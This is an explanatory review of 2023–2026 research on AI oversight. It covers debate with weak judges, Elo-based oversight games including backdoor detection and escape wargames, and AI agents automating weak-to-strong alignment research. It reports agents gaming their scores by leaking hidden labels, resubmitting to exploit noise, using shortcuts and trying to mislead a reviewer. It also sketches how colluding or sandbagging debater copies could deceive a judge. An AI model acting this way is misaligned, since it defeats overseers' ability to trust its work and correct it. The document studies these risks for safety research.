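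The judges may have done badly partly because developers train models far more to answer questions directly than to judge debates. Kenton and colleagues suggested that some training in judging might help.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* studied the ability gap again in 2026, with newer models and a different kind of debate. One copy of the strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution, and another copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees. The weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decides whether the solution is correct. For comparison, the proposer also defends its solution without a critic. The problems were programming tasks with automatic tests and visual logic puzzles with known solutions, so researchers could check every verdict.

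The study scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approved every solution when 60% were correct would have an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of 37.5%.

| Task | Strong model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
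| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

The changes of +1.4 and −0.2 points are small enough to be due to chance, so the critic helped three of the five judges. With simpler instructions, the larger Qwen pair gained 7.3 points.

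Judges improved when the critic was better than they were at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The strong model's advantage at solving problems doesn't explain the pattern, since the largest advantage on the programming tasks, 13 points, came with no improvement. In the two pairs with no improvement, critic and judge were about equally good at judging solutions. Those judges also did much less checking of their own once a critic was present, and they summarized its opinion, while the judges that improved tried to verify it.

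The study presents this explanation as only a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairs of models. It is still useful because developers could measure both conditions before relying on a critic, if they have some similar tasks with known answers.

Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. For the three judges that benefited, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions they approved by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct ones as before. Approving wrong work is the more dangerous mistake when verdicts serve as rewards, but this study did not train the proposer on the verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the lower approval rate would last under such training.

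Adding further rounds of argument to a solution, one critique and a verdict made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues had similarly found no significant difference between one round and three. Neither study gives much support to the original hope that a long exchange would expose flaws that a single critique could not.

### Debate among four oversight games

Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how oversight changes as the gap between the models grows. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. For every game, they gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess. If the opponent's rating is higher than the overseer's by *d* points, the overseer's chance of winning is

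1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

An overseer whose opponent is rated 400 points higher in the game has about a one in eleven chance of winning. Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They fitted lines showing how skill at each game changes with general ability.

They used these lines to study a form of bootstrapping, in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose overseeing the strongest model directly would work 50% of the time. Two smaller steps would do better if each worked 80% of the time (64% overall), but worse if each worked 65% of the time (42% overall). The table gives the estimated success with the best number of steps, when the strongest model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

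| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must notice hidden behavior in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

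*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites this comparison as showing that debate has the highest success rate of the four. But a debate judge who flips a coin is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. An estimate of 51.7% means the judge gains almost nothing from the debate.

These estimates for a 400-point gap are also extrapolations, because the models that Engels and colleagues tested differed by at most 274 points in general ability. The fitted lines may not continue that far in either direction. The games are simplified too. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and more capable models were better at producing backdoors that worked but no better at making them hard to notice.

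The lines are more informative than the estimates. On most of the debate question sets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters neither helped nor harmed the judge. Khan and colleagues had found that stronger debaters made judges clearly more accurate, and Kenton and colleagues had found a small improvement. The three studies used different tasks and models, but none found that stronger debaters reliably made the judge worse, whereas more persuasive consultants did. In Backdoor Code, where nobody argues on the overseer's behalf, greater capability helped the opponent much more than the overseer.

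### Arguing a false answer on instruction

When researchers assign a debater to defend a false answer, what it tells the judge resembles what a deceptive model would say. But the two differ in how well they lie and which questions they lie about, and both differences can make the judge look more reliable.

Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 was a consultant for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, because GPT-4 lied so badly that judges could tell. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. Kenton and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both warned that their models had been through training that encourages honesty, which may have weakened the dishonest side. A model with more practice at deception might fool judges more often.

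Assigning answers to the consultant also means that half of them are wrong, and that the wrong ones fall on easy and hard questions alike. A model that chose when to deceive could lie only on questions the judge was likely to get wrong. It could also lie so rarely that the judge had good reason to trust it. A judge who always believed a consultant that was honest 99% of the time would accept every lie.

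Kenton and colleagues came closer to this situation with *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen, and *open debate*, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have chosen and the other has to argue against that answer. They reused existing conversations, selecting those in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. That answer was correct on 88% of the questions with hidden articles, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images.

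In open consultancy, the judge was about equally likely to be convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. Overall accuracy could still be high because the consultant was usually right. If the consultant is right on 84% of questions and the judge always agrees, the judge also scores 84% without catching any mistakes. In open debate, the judge was much better at noticing when the strong model's choice was wrong, but somewhat more likely to reject a correct one. On the hidden articles, open consultancy gave the higher overall accuracy.

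The better method therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For ordinary questions, a judge might reasonably accept the consultant's answer. For training, or when one bad approval could do serious harm, it may be worth losing some correct answers.

The judge also did worse when a consultant argued for a wrong answer it had chosen itself than when the researchers had assigned it one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, so the judge is less able to work out the answer alone. The consultant had answered these questions wrongly by mistake and had not selected them to deceive anyone. A model that did select them for that purpose could make the judge's task even harder.

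In the 2026 study with a proposer and a critic, both models also argued for what they had concluded themselves. This makes the comparison between debate and consultancy fairer, because neither condition requires a model to lie, but it removes the feature that Bowman and colleagues valued. The study provides good evidence about catching a strong model's honest mistakes but little about catching its lies.

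### When both debaters want the judge to fail

An opponent protects the judge only if it tries to win. Engels and colleagues noted that advanced models might instead collaborate to deceive the judge, but did not study this possibility. The risk is serious because the debaters are usually copies of the same model. If that model is scheming, both copies may try to make the same false answer win.

Suppose both copies of the model want a judge to approve a monitoring system with a hidden flaw. The copy assigned to criticize the design could complain about its cost, concede a technical point and never mention the flaw. To the judge, this would look like a normal debate that the design's defender had won. A critic that is free to agree, as in the 2026 study, would make deception even easier because it could simply endorse the design.

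Debaters already make mistakes like this without cooperating. Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict. Khan and colleagues likewise found that the most common cause of error was a weak argument for the correct answer, usually because the debater chose poor quotations. A debater that sandbagged by deliberately leaving out the best quotation could produce the same transcript.

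Training that rewards only the winner of each debate should make this less common, because a copy that loses on purpose gives up reward. None of the experiments described here trained model debaters with such a reward. Even with one, if two copies cooperated on only one question in 10,000, they would rarely do so during training, which would leave little chance to correct the behavior. The reward also cannot change the models after training ends.

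A red team could test for this by training both debaters to get a false answer accepted while appearing to disagree, then comparing the judge's accuracy with its accuracy in ordinary debates on the same questions. Consultancy would be the natural baseline. If the judge did no better with two cooperating debaters than with one dishonest consultant, the second debater would have appeared to scrutinize the first without helping the judge.

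## Evidence on whether benchmark gains carry over

Researchers introduced PGR to measure how much of a strong model's ability weak supervision brings out. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents try to maximize it. In five days, the agents reached 0.97 on a task where human researchers had reached 0.23. The agents' best method also worked well on mathematics and partly on programming, but a trial on one of Anthropic's production models produced no significant improvement. The agents also found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with weak supervision. PGR doesn't measure whether the overseen model resists its supervisor, so the agents had no reason to work on that problem.

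### A research problem with an automatic score

Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether AI agents could do alignment research by themselves. Most of this research is hard to grade because experts may disagree about, for example, whether an experiment shows that a model is honest. Weak-to-strong training is an exception, because researchers can calculate a PGR for any proposed method without judging the idea behind it. The team calls such problems "outcome-gradable". Two of its members, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, also worked on the original 2023 experiment.

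The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about 4 billion. Both models are openly available. Each task was a choice between two answers. The student judged which of two chat responses people would prefer, or whether a solution to a mathematics problem or a program was correct. Some test questions were harder than the training questions or came from other sources.

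Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including plain fine-tuning on the weak labels and training the student to write critiques for its teacher. Their best PGR on chat preferences was 0.23. This task resembles reward modeling, which had given the worst results in 2023.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the chat task in separate workspaces, sharing findings and code. They couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit the student's predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR. Each copy got a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that inspect a model's internals. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Without separate starting points, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little less than three times the human result.

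The comparison between the agents and the human researchers is uneven. The two researchers would have put in 112 hours if they worked eight-hour days for a week, about a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. But extra agent time is cheap at $22 per hour, which is a large part of the case for using agents.

### How the agents' methods work

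Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods in detail.

| Method | How it works | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search | Finds a pattern in the student's internals that gives the same verdict whichever response comes first, favors weak labels that agree with it, then adjusts the student to be more confident and consistent | 0.93 |
| Label correction | Combines the student's own opinion with an estimate of how reliable the teacher is on each example | 0.78 |
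| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the way the student groups similar examples | 0.75 |
| Curriculum | Trains first on the labels the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Moves labels toward 50/50 on the examples the student learns least from | 0.62 |

Label correction uses Bayes' rule to combine the student's prediction with the teacher's label. Suppose the untrained student gives response A an 80% chance of being the better one, but the teacher prefers B. If the teacher is right about 60% of examples like this, A's chance drops to 73%, so the corrected label favors A. If the teacher is right about 90% of them, A's chance drops to 31% and the label stays B. The method trains the student on the corrected labels, uses the trained student to re-estimate the teacher's reliability, and repeats.

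All of these methods except the curriculum use the student's own features, predictions or learning to determine which weak labels are reliable. The 2023 confidence loss also relied on the idea that a capable student is often right when it disagrees with its teacher.

Wen and colleagues found most of the methods simple and intuitive but called some alien, including overlap density. Checking the methods took them far less time than inventing them would have. They expect that to change if agents are rewarded only for results, because some ideas may then become too hard for people to verify.

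### From the chat task to a production model

Wen and colleagues took two of the methods developed on chat preferences and applied them to mathematics and programming. They could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still twice the human baseline. The runner-up reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on programming. It relied on the untrained student's predictions, which were much less accurate for programs.

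Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The full report gives a gain of half a point, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as label correction, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method that reached a PGR of 0.97 has therefore apparently not been tested with the production system.

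Label correction needs a student model that makes fairly confident predictions before training, and on Anthropic's preference data the model's predictions were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those predictions in the wrong way, since they had the model choose between A and B without reasoning first. The evidence for the agents' methods therefore comes from a single pair of small models, though one failed trial doesn't show that the methods can't work on large ones.

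Anthropic concludes that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. It recommends giving agents several subjects to work on at once and testing their methods on entirely new data.

### Raising the score without better supervision

Some of the agents' entries reached a high PGR without using the teacher's labels or the student's hidden abilities. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it had the student always choose that answer. On programming, agents tested the programs to see which ones worked. They also worked out which model had written each program and which models tended to be right.

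Agents used other tricks to exploit the scoring. They recovered some hidden labels by watching how the score responded to small changes in their predictions. They also trained the same method repeatedly from different random starting points and kept the highest score. Suppose a method's true PGR is 0.90, and chance typically moves the measured value up or down by 0.03. The best of 20 attempts will then score about 0.96 on average, even though the method hasn't improved. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions made their test set more like material the agents could practice on.

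The researchers had worked hard to remove shortcuts from the data, but none of them predicted the ones the agents found. Limiting submissions suppressed the shortcuts only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work. Testing on questions from other sources didn't reliably expose the shortcuts either, because the same shortcuts worked on those questions. The researchers therefore restricted the main competition to chat preferences, the task that was hardest to game. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

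PGR compares three accuracies, regardless of how the student achieved its own. Running a program against tests is normally a good way to oversee it. It counts as cheating in this experiment only because the programming task stands in for work that nobody can test. PGR doesn't show whether the agents ran tests, so the researchers had to enforce this restriction by reading what the agents had done.

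In one respect, the competition between agents resembled the real oversight problem more closely than their assigned task did. The Claude agents could see how their evaluator responded and adapt to it, whereas the Qwen student in the task could not influence its teacher. The evaluator also had weaknesses that its designers didn't know about. The score wasn't used to train the agents, so the pressure was weaker than in reinforcement learning, but it still led to several kinds of cheating.

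### Work that does not raise the number

The agents reached 0.97, which is also the score of the student that approves every backdoor in the earlier example. Nothing suggests that the Qwen student had a hidden flaw, but no one could have detected one from the score.

Scoring agents only on PGR also affects what they study. Burns and colleagues used PGR alongside other tests and listed the ways their experiment differed from the future problem. An agent told to raise PGR has no incentive to examine those differences. For example, testing its method on a student that sandbags, like the models in the 2026 sandbagging study, would not change its score.

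PGR can even favor methods that are less safe with a student that resists. Label correction, like the confidence loss, can let a scheming student's confidence override the teacher's correct labels. A method that stayed closer to the teacher's labels might avoid this, but it would usually give a lower PGR with an honest student, and the agents had only honest students to work with.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) use PGR as an example of a measure that people devise and agents then optimize in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a UK AISI paper. They argue that nobody can directly measure whether an advanced system is aligned, because that would require putting it where it could do serious harm and seeing what happens. Researchers therefore have to measure something else and judge how much it reveals about the system. That judgment is hard to check, and people may get it wrong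 even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues also warn against treating studies with the same weakness as independent evidence. Suppose each of ten studies has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their weaknesses are unrelated, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If they would all fail for the same reason, such as assuming that the student doesn't resist, the chance is still 20%. Agents could quickly produce hundreds of methods with a high PGR, but this wouldn't strengthen the evidence that any of them works on a student that resists.

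A few smaller experiments show how agents can pursue a score at the expense of its purpose. Arcadia Impact, which runs its own automated alignment experiments, describes three in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. In one, agents had to gather evidence for a blog post, and another model graded the result. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had detected random variation in the grades and kept resubmitting the same text to get a higher grade by chance. When the researchers intervened, the agents kept following their original instruction to maximize the score.

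The agents had to give a model a hidden behavior that would survive further training. In the most successful of the three runs, they reached the top score almost immediately, which made the score useless. They then devised harder tests and used them to find a method that worked. A second run went much the same way. This is only one task, but it suggests that the agents could pursue the real aim once they could no longer improve their score.

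Telling an agent its real goal may not stop it from optimizing for the scores it can see. One reader of the Arcadia Impact post told Claude that the goal was to do well on a hidden test set and that the visible scores were only a guide, but Claude's last 13 submissions still differed only in their random starting points.

### The case for starting with a scorable problem

Anthropic says Wen and colleagues deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that their result doesn't mean current models are general-purpose alignment scientists.

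A more ambitious claim is that progress on weak-to-strong training could help with problems that have no automatic score. If agents found a method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train other agents to judge work that is hard to verify, such as whether a research project is well planned, which would make that work easier to score. People would supply imperfect judgments, and the method would draw out the model's better ones.

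This argument depends on the method carrying over from tasks with known answers to tasks without them. The fall from 0.94 on mathematics to 0.47 on programming shows that results can vary a lot even among tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues add that when nobody can evaluate the real task, nobody can directly measure whether the method has carried over. Researchers would need either a theory that predicts when it will carry over or a better way to evaluate the real task, and finding that better way is the original oversight problem.

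The other argument is that human effort is most useful in designing evaluations that agents can improve on without gaming them. If agents can try hundreds of ideas cheaply, people no longer have to supply most of the ideas or run the experiments, so evaluation design becomes the bottleneck. The study supports this well, since the researchers' main difficulty was keeping the score meaningful while the agents raised it.

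Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, reached a similar view a month earlier. He argues that the hard part is turning a vague concern into a precise question and judging whether the question captures the concern. AI can suggest precise versions, but he didn't expect it to replace human judgment of them within 18 months. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people direct research agents as they create benchmarks, and found that people still played a pivotal role in coming up with the ideas. The agents were also not good enough at finding hacks, so for now they can't be relied on to check each other's scores.

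Better evaluations could reintroduce resistance to supervision. For example, researchers could give the agents students that sandbag or deceive, and score the most dangerous cases separately. But someone has to decide that resistance matters before the agents begin, because the agents will not discover this by raising PGR.

### Scoring misbehavior directly

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a different task in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Copies of Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and power seeking.

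For each kind, the agents worked on three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which drops sharply if any one score is low. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.55 but a geometric mean of 0.32. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and another model checked each method's code for forbidden shortcuts before training began.

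They then tested the results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and with Petri, which puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehavior. For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the models behaved better in almost all of the Petri tests. But the gains did not generalize when the agents had only one benchmark to improve. This supports Anthropic's advice, given after the April study, to have agents work on several tasks at once.

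Cheating was less of a problem in this study, though the two studies can't be compared directly. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of these became a reported method. In most of them, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The researchers caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

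The new target measures part of what PGR left out. A model that lies under pressure now scores worse, and the agents are rewarded for finding ways to stop the lying. But the study has no weak supervisor, because the benchmarks can detect the misbehavior they test for and the agents were far more capable than the small models they trained. Chen and colleagues contrast these failures with scalable oversight, which they class as hard to supervise. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

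Benchmarks also cover only the kinds of deception that someone has thought to test, and a model that recognizes the tests might behave well only on them. Chen and colleagues list rare and unknown failures among the open problems. They didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

One smaller trial came closer to having a weaker system align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable by one general index (158 against 156). According to Anthropic, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus after its full alignment training. This is a more encouraging result on a production-grade model than the one in April. However, Sonnet had been optimizing the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent check. The researchers did reject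 methods that made the model more aware of being tested, which removes one way of raising the score without improving behavior elsewhere.
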